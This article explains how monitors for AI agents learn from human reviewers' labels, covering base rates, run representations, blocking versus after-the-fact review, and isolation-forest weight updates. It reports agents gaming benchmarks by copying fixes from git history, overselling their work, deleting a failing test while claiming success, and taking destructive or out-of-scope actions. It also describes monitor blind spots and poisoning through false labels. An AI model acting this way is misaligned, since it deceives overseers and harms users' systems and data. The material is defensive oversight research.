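# Monitors for AI agents that learn from reviewers whose standards change

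## Anomaly detectors, AI agents and the people who review them

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for records that do not fit the rest of a data set. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, and security teams use it to find intruders in computer logs. In the simplest form, a program ranks records by how unusual they are, and people review them from the top of the list. In active (or interactive) anomaly detection, the program also uses the reviewers' verdicts to update the ranking. Most of the methods come from computer security, astronomy and general machine learning. Since 2025, researchers have also been applying related ideas to AI agents.

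An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, by calling tools, running code or sending messages. A run is the full record of one agent's work on one task, often called a "trajectory" or "transcript" in papers. A monitor is a program that scores runs, or single actions inside them, while the agents are in use, and flags, delays or blocks some of them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Separate AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

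Most of what reviewers see is undramatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code; some are stored on the programmer's own machine and others on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo, but a team that keeps backups of everything might not mind.

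Whether a run is concerning therefore depends on who is judging it. The overseers are the people responsible for the agents, and their definition is the standard they currently use to decide which runs are concerning, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reviewer is an overseer, or someone working for one, who reads a flagged run and calls it concerning or harmless. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations' own rules and users' shifting expectations shape what counts as acceptable, and that developers can hardly list all of this in advance. Yet most guardrails for agents (monitors that allow or refuse an action) use a general definition of harm that their makers fixed before deployment.

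### Unusual runs and concerning runs

A detector works on numbers, so engineers reduce each record to a list of features. For a run, these are perhaps how many files the agent changed and which commands it used. The detector estimates from past data how common each pattern is and gives rarer patterns higher anomaly scores. One simple score is the negative natural logarithm of the estimated frequency, so a pattern found in one run out of 10 scores 2.3, and a pattern found in one out of 10,000 scores 9.2. Das, Wong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, start from a detector of roughly this kind, which averages such scores over many rough histograms of the same data. Isolation forests, another common family, score a record by how few random cuts separate it from the others. Both kinds of detector rank records by how unusual they are and do not take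 harm into account.

An outlier is a statistically unusual run, whether or not anyone objects to it. Das and colleagues use "anomaly" for what the analyst wants to find, and write that "not all outliers are anomalies and not all anomalies are outliers".

For a harmless outlier, take the password file on an ordinary computer, an example from Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*. Programs read this file in a pattern unlike that of other system files, so a detector may well rank it high. A security analyst knows the reason and has no interest in it. (Siddiqui and colleagues call the records that do matter "aliens" and the rest "nominals".)

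AI agents provide the opposite case. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair a known fault in a real software project. Some agents ran `git log`, an everyday programming command that lists a project's past changes, found the official repair in the history and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to a language model acting as judge, which passed it as "a routine investigation step". The judge recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit. The command was not especially rare either, as 79 of one coding model's 4,006 actions involved it. A comparison with four other models, which used it far less, made it visible. Whether something is an outlier depends partly on what it is compared with, and even then Zhong and colleagues warn that many distinctive patterns are just legitimate differences in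 strategy.

Better statistics alone will not close this gap. If harmless activity is very varied, much of it will look unusual, and if someone is trying to pass for normal, their runs will look ordinary. Das and colleagues conclude that the designer has to choose features that separate harmless runs from harmful ones. Feedback lets reviewers make part of that choice.

### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

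1. The monitor gives every run an anomaly score.
2. It chooses a few runs to show. In the simplest version these are the highest-scoring runs that nobody has judged yet.
3. Reviewers read them and return a label for each, concerning or harmless.
4. The monitor updates its scoring, so that runs resembling the concerning ones rise and runs resembling the harmless ones sink. Then it scores again.

The loop continues until reviewers have used up the label budget, which is the number of runs they can judge in a given time. Das and colleagues expected fewer than 100 labels for most applications.

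Suppose that 150 of today's top 200 runs come from one harmless nightly job that rewrites thousands of files. A fixed detector will put the job at the top again tomorrow. If the detector learns from the reviewers, the job drops down the list after they reject it a few times, and they can spend those hours on something else. Das, Islam and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* that unsupervised detectors, which are built without labels, typically cannot correct their false alarms once they are in use. Their example is a network monitor that counts logins outside business hours. Once staff start working from home, that count may mean nothing, and the false alarms continue until somebody adjusts the detector.

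An ordinary classifier learns from labels only once. Its builders collect labelled examples, train the classifier on them, and test how well it predicts the labels of unseen examples. They need a good supply of concerning examples at the start, which many organisations do not have, and the definition of "concerning" stays fixed once the labels are collected. Das and colleagues instead count how many true anomalies the analyst has seen by the time the budget runs out, and do not score the detector on unseen data. That count seems more useful for a security team with a fixed number of working hours.

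Analysts' feedback can greatly improve detection. In computer security, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI 2*, ran a daily loop over three months of logs from a large online platform, 3.6 billion lines in all. They combined outlier detection with a classifier that they retrained on the analysts' labels. By the twelfth week, with analysts reviewing 200 events a day, the system detected 86.8% of the attacks. Outlier detection without feedback detected 7.9% with 200 events a day and 73.7% with 1,000. Averaged over the whole period, the improvement was smaller, a factor of 3.41. These figures cover only reported attacks, because unreported ones counted as legitimate activity in the data.

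### A running example: 100,000 runs a day

A hypothetical company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day. By the overseers' definition, 20 of these are concerning, and the reviewers have time to check 200. The monitor catches 90% of concerning runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |
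| Total | about 1,018 | about 98,982 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,018 flags, 18 (1.8%) are correct. The reviewers cannot read them all. If they pick 200 at random, they should expect to read three or four concerning runs (200 × 18 / 1,018 ≈ 3.5) and leave about fourteen unread.

The problem is the low base rate, the share of all runs that are concerning. Harmless runs outnumber concerning ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless runs can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer intrusions with rather similar numbers, using an example of a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to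 be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected, without measuring it, that security staff would by then have stopped responding.

Three standard measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are concerning, here 18 / 1,018 or 1.8%. Recall is the share of concerning runs that the monitor flags, here 18 / 20 or 90%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Here it is about 0.035.

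Recall for the whole arrangement, people included, is much worse than 90%, because the reviewers get to only three or four of the 20 concerning runs: about 18%. Now suppose the scores were good enough to put all 18 correctly flagged runs among the top 200. The reviewers would find every one of them in the same working day. Most of what a feedback loop can offer lies in that difference, between a pile of flags and a well-ordered one. A random audit, a review of runs drawn from all the traffic whatever their score, is no substitute for the ranking, since 200 audited runs a day would turn up one concerning run every 25 days on average. (Audits have other uses.)

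A monitor's F1 in one setting is a poor guide to its F1 in another, because F1 depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are concerning. The same monitor has an F1 of 0.94 on a benchmark where half the runs are concerning. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), an anomaly detector for agents' runs, reached between 0.88 and 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. Those scores aren't enough to work out how many false flags a reviewer would face in deployment without also knowing the base rate there.

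Anthropic tested its monitor for Claude Code on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it let 17% through. If those rates held for whole runs, the company in the example would get about 417 flags a day, of which 17 would be correct. But the rates are per action, and a run contains many actions. If each run had 100 checked actions and errors were independent, a third of harmless runs would contain at least one false block. This is tolerable for Anthropic's purpose because a blocked agent usually just tries another way, but it would not be if each block sent the run to a person.

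The figure of 20 concerning runs is an assumption that depends heavily on the definition of "concerning". In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce used a language-model judge to grade 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, it found severe overselling, where an agent misleads the user about how complete or well tested its work is, in 1.8% of sessions. If an overseer counted all of those as concerning, the example would have 1,800 concerning runs a day instead of 20. With the same error rates, about 62% of the monitor's flags would then be correct. Reviewers picking 200 flags at random would find about 124 concerning runs, but that is still only 7% of the total. Changing the definition alone can therefore change whether the monitor most needs fewer false flags or more reviewers.

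### Changing standards and wrong labels

Three kinds of change can make a monitor's verdicts differ from its overseers' verdicts. Traffic drift is a change in what the agents do while the definition of concerning behavior stays the same, as when a new model starts deleting branches twice as often. Definition drift is a change in the verdict that the same run should get, as when a company decides that any deletion on the shared server is now concerning. Rater drift is an unintended change in how reviewers apply the definition, as when tired reviewers start approving runs they should flag.

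Traffic drift and definition drift can happen together. When the office in the earlier example moves to home working, night logins become more common, which is traffic drift, and they no longer warrant a look, which is definition drift. The two are hard to tell apart from the flags alone.

There is some evidence that tiredness affects people who supervise agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission before it acted. In each session, one request was secretly replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the company's automatic monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were programmers interrupted in the middle of a task, in a test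 environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a reviewer whose job is to read flagged runs may well do better. But a monitor that treated all of the testers' approvals as correct labels would have learned to allow dangerous commands.

In a feedback loop, a wrong label affects both its own run and the scores of similar later runs. Honest mistakes are fairly common. Kim and colleagues note that users disagree, blame the wrong cause for a failure, or report a preference as a safety problem. Someone might also send false labels on purpose, to teach the monitor to ignore what they plan to do. The feedback channel, meaning every route by which verdicts, reports and written policies reach the monitor and change it, therefore needs its own protection, in addition to protection for the agents and the monitor.

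## What a monitor sees of an agent's run, and when it can act

A monitor scores a run from its features, such as the number of files the agent touched, so a reviewer's label on one run changes the scores of other runs only through those features. Two runs with the same features always get the same score, however many labels reviewers give. Engineers usually choose the features before anyone has labelled a run, so they also decide, often without meaning to, which distinctions reviewers can later teach the monitor.

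A monitor works from a log of the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, the agent's messages, and often reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. Language models that serve as monitors read the actions, the written reasoning or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

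### Four ways to describe a run

Suppose a user asks an agent to compile a report on last week's outages and put it on the team's internal drive. The run has six steps:

1. The agent reads 14 log files.
2. It writes the report.
3. It uploads the report to the internal drive, and the upload fails.
4. It tries again, and the upload fails again.
5. It publishes the report on a public code-sharing site.
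6. It posts the link in the team's chat.

The run is hypothetical, but Anthropic lists something very like step 5 among the actions that its monitor stopped inside the company.

Counts and statistics are the simplest description of a run. This run has 6 steps, 14 files read, 1 file written, 3 hosts contacted (1 of them outside the company), 2 failed calls and no requests for extra permissions. Ordinary detectors such as isolation forests can use these numbers directly. Engineers can also keep several sets of statistics, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with 20 sets, or "views", of computer-security data from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Reviewers can teach the monitor any new standard that can be expressed in terms of these numbers, for example that it is now concerning to contact an outside host or read more than 1,000 files. They cannot teach it that publishing is fine when the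 user asked for it, or that an agent should stop and ask after a failed upload, because the counts contain neither the request nor the order of the steps.

Let φ(x) be the features of run x and s the scoring function, so that the monitor ranks runs by s(φ(x)). Labels change s but not φ, so if φ(x) = φ(y), the two runs get the same score whatever the labels are. Suppose that 100 runs share the counts above, and that 30 of them published to a public page and 70 to a private page on the same site. If the overseers object only to the public ones, the monitor can either flag all 100 and be wrong about 70, or pass all 100 and be wrong about 30. More labels would improve its estimate of the 30% but wouldn't help it tell which runs were public.

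A text embedding keeps more of the content. It is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An engineer can embed each step of a run and average the lists into one for the whole run. Reviewers could then probably teach the monitor a standard about subject matter (say, that anything about outages is now sensitive) with few labels, since runs on the same subject have similar lists.

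But averaging discards the order of the steps and dilutes each one. If one step out of n moves by δ in the embedding space, the average moves by δ/n, so step 5 makes up a sixth of the average for this run and would make up a sixtieth in a run with 60 steps. Small differences in wording are also a problem, because two commands that differ only in whether they publish to a "private" or a "public" page will tend to have similar embeddings. Reviewers might need to provide many labels before the monitor can tell them apart.

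A step sequence keeps the agent's steps in order: read, write, upload, upload, publish, post. This lets reviewers object to publishing right after a failed upload and still accept it elsewhere. If the monitor also has the user's request, reviewers can make exceptions for agents that were only following it. Their labels still can't teach the monitor a distinction that the steps don't record. If the command in step 5 names a page but doesn't show who can open it, the monitor can't learn to tell public pages from private ones.

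Typed events turn each step into a form with fixed fields, as in Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, whose forms have eight. Step 5 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for step 5 |
|---|---|
| Actor | the agent |
| Action | publish |
| Data | outage report, confidential |
| Recipient | public website, outside the company |
| Purpose | share the report with the team |
| Authorization | none for this site |

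The rule "No confidential data to outside recipients" is now a condition on two fields, and the overseers can relax it for one trusted partner by changing a single value. But each field has a fixed list of possible entries. If the only entries for data are "public" and "confidential", reviewers cannot allow outage reports to be sent while blocking customer names. A rule that looks at one event at a time will also miss a pattern spread over several steps, unless a field records the earlier steps. A person or program also has to fill in the fields. The log often doesn't show whether the user had authorised an action, and the right entry is then "unknown".

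When a new definition depends on information missing from the record, engineers have to add that information first. Anthropic gave its monitor for Claude Code new rules about where agents may share sensitive material. To make the rules enforceable, it also had the software check before a code upload whether the destination was public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another.

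Some evidence suggests that additions like this help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against the monitor, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more facts about its surroundings, along with the new rules. Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Because the rules and the facts changed together, the test can't separate their effects, but rules about public destinations could hardly have worked without information about destinations.

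### Two detectors built for agents' runs

*Trajectory Guard* first tried the obvious approach of averaging off-the-shelf embeddings of the steps and giving the result to a standard detector. An isolation forest reached an F1 of 0.53. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, reached 0.55. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses normal data and flags whatever it reconstructs poorly, did best with 0.69. A program that flagged every run would have scored about 0.63, higher than the first two detectors, because the test had 836 faulty runs and 1,000 sound ones.

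The paper's explanation, averaging, is probably part of the reason, but these detectors also had no access to the user's task. Many of the errors were steps that make sense alone but are out of place in that task, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a job on a customer's phone contract. When the embedding model was tuned to place each task close to its own run, F1 rose to about 0.82, even though the method still ignored the order of the steps.

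The final model adds order. One part of it turns the task into 128 numbers. Another part, a recurrent network, reads the steps one by one and updates a running summary, also of 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from the summary. Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The contrastive term is small when a task lies closer to its own run than to the runs for other tasks. The reconstruction term is the squared error in the rebuilt steps. A run can therefore look anomalous because it doesn't suit the task or because its steps form an unfamiliar sequence. On a validation set, the contrastive term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction term alone 0.75, and both together 0.92.

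The model was trained on 5,752 sound runs, some from business assistants in fields like banking and telecoms. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other sound runs. The model was also tested on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained sound runs, so these two tests couldn't measure false alarms, and flagging everything would have scored 100%.

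The model's clearest advantage is speed. It needs 32 milliseconds per run on a modest graphics chip, while three language-model judges, called over the internet, took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. The best judge was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 against the model's 0.92. The model's accuracy falls as runs get longer, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because it summarises each run in 128 numbers, whatever the run's length. This is a serious limitation for monitoring coding agents, which can work for hours.

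The synthetic results imply that the model flagged about 5% of sound runs. At that rate, for the company with 100,000 runs a day, it would falsely flag roughly 5,000 sound runs each day and correctly flag about 18 of the 20 concerning ones.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, wanted a detector that identifies both whether a run goes wrong and at which step. Training one required faulty runs with the fault marked, but existing collections consisted almost entirely of successful demonstrations. They built their own data set, TrajBench, from expert runs on 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web browsing. They picked a step, usually away from the start, planted an error there, and had a strong language model write the rest of the run as if the error had happened. Because they chose the step, they knew where the error was without anyone having to label it. TrajBench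 pairs each of its 31,742 faulty runs with the sound run it came from. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%.

The planted errors come in three types. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool. In process inefficiency, it completes the task but loops or takes detours. In unwarranted continuation, it keeps working although the task is impossible or already finished.

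Four general-purpose models without special training did poorly on these, with recall between 28% and 70%, because they tended to assume that the agent was right. None located the fault in more than about 9% of cases. To count as locating it, a model had to give the right step and describe the error there. The researchers required both because they had found that models could get the step number right about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong.

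Training one of the four models on TrajBench raised its recall from 69% to 82%, and its success at locating faults from under 6% to 54%. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without runs from embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space, and then tested it on embodied runs. It detected faulty runs almost as well as the version trained on embodied runs, but located only 38% of the faults, against 53%. They conclude that general-purpose models fail at this regardless of scale, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the far larger models that companies now use as monitors.

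Both detectors learn a fixed notion of error, based largely on whether the agent did its task properly, and neither learns from reviewers. In the outage example, TrajAD's categories might well cover the repeated upload in step 4, which few overseers would mind. They might also cover step 5, as a failure to put the report where the user wanted it. Neither judgment would depend on whether the report was confidential. If the overseers decided that outage reports could be public, someone would have to build new training data and retrain the detector.

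### One action, one run or many runs

A monitor can score a single action, a whole run or a collection of runs, and some standards make sense at only one of these levels.

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code judges one action at a time, with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls as context. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, partly because an agent's explanations can sway the verdict. Including them made the monitor worse on a test set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Removing the user's messages as well led it to block actions that users had plainly asked for. But if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Feedback can't fix this, because the monitor doesn't see the tool results.

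A monitor's designers choose what counts as one action. Anthropic's monitor treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and when an agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script's contents.

Other problems only appear across a run. In one session from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a user asked an agent to update a project's tests. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, then said in its final summary that the tests were converted. Programmers often delete tests for good reasons, and the summary looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to see both to object. The drawback of scoring whole runs is that a label like "concerning" on a run of 60 steps doesn't identify the step at fault. A detector like TrajAD could narrow it down, though it would still be wrong nearly half the time.

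Some patterns appear only across many runs. If 50 agents each email 20 customers, each agent may stay under its own limit while the company sends 1,000 emails. The heavy use of `git log` that Zhong and colleagues noticed also takes a comparison of many runs to detect. Overseers can set standards for how often something happens across runs, for instance that agents may oversell their work in no more than 1% of sessions. The remedy for a problem of this kind is usually to change the agent or its instructions, since stopping one run would achieve little.

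### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Monitors can check an action before it happens or read the record afterwards. Liu and colleagues propose a middle course for TrajAD, which would check the run every few steps, halt it when something is wrong, and return it to the state before the error.

| | Block before the action | Check every few steps | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | at every checked action | at every check | none |
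| Cost of a false alarm | a retry or an interruption | a halt and some repeated work | a reviewer's time |
| Harm done before a correct flag | none from that action | whatever happened since the last check | possibly all of it |

Over a run with 200 checked actions, the delays would add up to about six seconds at Trajectory Guard's speed and about two minutes with a judge that takes 0.6 seconds per check. Companies therefore check only some actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and ran without review. The other 720 would have needed a user's decision under manual approval. A second agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way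 to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Blocking only works if false alarms are rare, but reducing them means missing more real cases. Anthropic's monitor has two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real cases of overstepping. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, then reviews the flagged actions. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of real cases. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there.

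The argument for accepting all this is that some harm cannot be undone. In another incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran. Returning to an earlier state, as TrajAD would, cannot retrieve a report that strangers have already downloaded.

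Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the monitor checked actions. The gap is only suggestive because blocking was optional at the time, a model did the grading, and flagged sessions are not typical.

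Later review is good enough when people can still reverse the damage. Anthropic's monitor lets agents edit files inside the project without a check because people can inspect the edits afterwards in the project's version history. Later review can also use slower methods and take in the whole run, including how it ended. OpenAI's first system for monitoring its internal coding agents worked this way. The trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the system covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. Many of the alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but it is hard to know how much it missed, because employees may overlook the same things. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*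 (2026) describes a newer system whose layers run from probes that read a model's internal activity, through a model that reviews the run and an agent that investigates it, to a human response.

When a monitor acts also affects what it can learn. If the overseers change their definition, they can rescore stored runs under the new one, provided the logs contain the information it requires. Blocked actions are harder to label because they have no outcome. For example, a reviewer labeling the blocked deletion of some old branches has to guess whether anyone would have missed them.

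## How one reviewer's label changes the anomaly score

A reviewer's label applies to one run, but the monitor must use it to rescore all the others. The best-studied ways of doing this start from an isolation forest, which scores a run by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Oregon State University developed ways to attach adjustable weights to such a forest, and astronomers still use one of their methods. The evidence comes from benchmark data, computer security and astronomy, apart from two studies of AI agents.

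### How an isolation forest scores a run

A program builds the forest without any labels:

1. It draws a random sample of runs, often 256 of them.
2. It picks one feature at random, such as the number of files changed, and a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample.
3. It cuts the sample in two at that value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 inside each part until every run is alone.
5. It builds more trees in the same way, usually 100 in all, each from a new sample.

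Suppose that five runs changed 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000 files. A random cut between 2 and 1,000 has a 995/998 (99.7%) chance of falling above 5, so the first cut almost always isolates the 1,000-file run. The other four then need one to three more cuts. Because cuts are random, the number needed to isolate a run varies from tree to tree, but the average over 100 trees varies much less.

Each cut is a fork in the tree, the lines between forks are its edges, and each path ends in a leaf. The depth of a run is the number of edges on its path. If d is a run's average depth over all the trees and N is the sample size, the usual score is

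s = 2^(−d / c(N)), with c(N) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N − 1).

The constant c(N) is roughly the depth to expect when nothing stands out, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A run with that average depth scores 0.5. An average depth of 5 gives a score of 0.71, and an average depth of 15 gives 0.36.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. *Coniferest* (Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues, 2024) puts a minus sign in front of this formula, so its software gives the strangest cases the lowest scores. In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more suspicious case.

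### Putting weights on the cuts

To let labels change the ranking, number all the edges in the forest and give each edge e a weight w_e. Let φ_e(x) be 1 if run x crosses edge e and 0 if it does not. The run's total is then

T(x) = sum over all edges of w_e × φ_e(x),

and its anomaly score is −T(x). If every weight is 1, the total simply counts the edges the run crosses, and the ranking is the isolation forest's own. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a weight as the cost of crossing an edge. Raising it makes every run that crosses the edge look less suspicious.

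*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) puts the weights on the forks and leaves instead, and shows that several published detectors are the same kind of model with different weights. HiLAD, a later system by Das and colleagues, puts them only on the leaves. A forest of 100 trees typically has 4,000 to 7,000 leaves, and each run falls into only 100 of them, one per tree.

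The shape of the trees determines how many runs a label affects. In an isolation forest, unusual runs end in shallow leaves that cover a large region, so a label on one run changes the scores of many others. Some other detectors grow every path to a fixed depth, and their leaves are so small that few runs share one. Das and colleagues had to reduce the depth of one such detector from 15 to 8 before labels helped much.

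In all of these versions, labels change only the weights, and the cuts stay where the program first put them. Labels therefore can't give different scores to two runs that no cut separates.

### Active Anomaly Discovery

Das and colleagues introduced Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD) in 2016 for their histogram-based detector and adapted it to isolation forests a year later. In each round, AAD shows the reviewer the highest-scoring unlabeled run, which is usually also an informative one to label. It then recomputes the weights from all the labels so far.

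The program first sets a cut-off score q so that a small share of runs, usually 3%, score above it. With 100,000 runs, q is the score of the 3,000th. Then it looks for weights that put the runs labelled concerning above q and the runs labelled harmless below it. For each labelled run with score s, the hinge loss measures how far the weights are from doing so:

- if the label is concerning, the loss is max(0, q − s);
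- if the label is harmless, the loss is max(0, s − q).

Suppose the cut-off is −8. A harmless run with a score of −6 adds a loss of 2, and a concerning run with a score of −11 adds a loss of 3. A harmless run at −9 adds nothing, because it is already below the cut-off, where harmless runs should be.

HiLAD's version for a fixed collection of data chooses the weights w that minimise

The formula adds three terms. The first is the average loss on concerning runs plus the average loss on harmless runs, both measured against the old cut-off score. The second is the same two averages measured against the run that was at the old cut-off. The third is λ × ‖w − w_uniform‖², which grows as w moves away from w_uniform.

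The losses appear twice because changing the weights also changes the cut-off. The first pair treats last round's cut-off as a fixed number. The second pair compares each labelled run with the run that was at the cut-off last round, rescored under the new weights.

Because the formula averages each kind of label separately, one concerning label among 99 harmless ones counts as much as the 99 combined. This is useful when concerning runs are rare, but it gives a mistaken "concerning" label the same large weight. Das and colleagues' 2017 version increases that weight further by multiplying the concerning average by 100, while the default multiplier in Kornilov and colleagues' software is 1.

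The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting equal values. HiLAD sets λ to 0.5 divided by the number of labels, so λ is 0.1 after 5 labels and 0.005 after 100. With few labels, the ranking stays close to the original, which limits how much a single odd verdict can distort it.

At the start, reviewers may have rejected several runs without finding a concerning one. The 2016 version then uses the run at the cut-off in place of a concerning one, so that rejected runs and similar runs still fall below it.

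On every benchmark in the 2016 tests, AAD found more anomalies than the same detector without feedback. On thyroid disease data, HiLAD later found up to 250% more anomalies than an isolation forest without feedback. HiLAD needed more queries to find its first anomalies when it started from random weights instead of equal ones. In all these tests, a program supplied the labels from the known answers and never made a mistake.

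The method thus depends on a forest that is already fairly good. Das and colleagues argue that the best weights usually lie close to equal weights, so a few labels are enough to find them. That may not hold for AI agents, because isolation forests missed nuances of meaning in agents' runs in the *Trajectory Guard* experiments. If the starting forest is poor, pulling the weights towards equal values keeps the detector close to that poor start, and reviewers would probably have to supply many more labels.

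### Updating the weights after each label

AAD solves a new optimisation problem every round and has several settings to choose. In 2018 Siddiqui and colleagues replaced this with a much simpler update, a form of online mirror descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each label.

Let y be +1 for a concerning label and −1 for a harmless one. The linear loss for the labelled run x is

L = y × T(x).

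This loss falls when a concerning run's total goes down or a harmless run's total goes up. Its slope with respect to a weight is y if the run crosses that edge and 0 otherwise. The program keeps a running value θ_e for each edge, which starts at 1, and takes a step of size η, the learning rate, against the slope:

θ_e ← θ_e − η × y × φ_e(x), then w_e = max(0, θ_e).

A harmless label adds η to every edge the run crossed, and a concerning label subtracts η. The second part, called a projection, replaces negative weights with zero, since negative weights would make little sense. Siddiqui and colleagues found that leaving out the projection did little harm.

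This example has three runs and seven edges, with all weights and the learning rate equal to 1. Run A crosses edges 1 and 2, run B crosses 1, 2 and 3, and run C crosses 4, 5, 6 and 7. A run with a lower total weight is more suspicious, so A is at the top of the list and a reviewer reads it first.

| Run | Edges crossed | Total at the start | Total if A is harmless | Total if A is concerning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
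| A | 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the reviewer calls A harmless, the weights of edges 1 and 2 rise from 1 to 2. B's total rises from 3 to 5 although nobody has read B. C's total stays at 4, so C overtakes B and is the next run the reviewer sees. If the reviewer calls A concerning, the same two weights fall to 0 and B moves further ahead of C. (In a real forest the paths are much longer, and A would also have edges that B does not cross.)

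With this loss, the labels simply add up. If h harmless and c concerning runs have crossed an edge, its weight is

w_e = max(0, 1 + η × (h − c)).

The order and age of the labels make no difference. If 30 harmless labels have raised an edge's weight, it takes 30 concerning ones to bring it back to 1, which could be a problem once the overseers change their definition of concerning. With the hinge loss, by contrast, a labelled run stops affecting the weights once it is well on the right side of the cut-off.

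The two approaches perform about equally well. On six benchmarks that the AAD researchers had used, the simpler update was better on three, about equal on two and slightly worse on one. The learning rate hardly needed tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues varied it on three benchmarks, where every value they tested from 0.05 to 10 beat having no feedback, and a rate of 1 worked well on all three.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a log-likelihood loss, which converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so lowering one run's probability raises others. It did somewhat better than the linear loss on benchmarks but takes more computing. A theoretical bound limits how far either loss can exceed the loss of the best fixed weights. But low loss is only a proxy for finding concerning runs, and they warn that it could fall without those runs ever reaching the top of the ranking.

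### How far a label spreads

Labeling run A harmless raises run B's total by η times the number of edges the two runs share, as long as no weight reaches zero. Runs are similar here if they passed through the same cuts. Two runs share no edges in a tree if its first cut separates them, and they share the whole path if they reach the same leaf.

The runs of the harmless nightly job in the earlier example share nearly all their edges, so a few rejections lower the anomaly scores of the whole group, which saves reviewers work.

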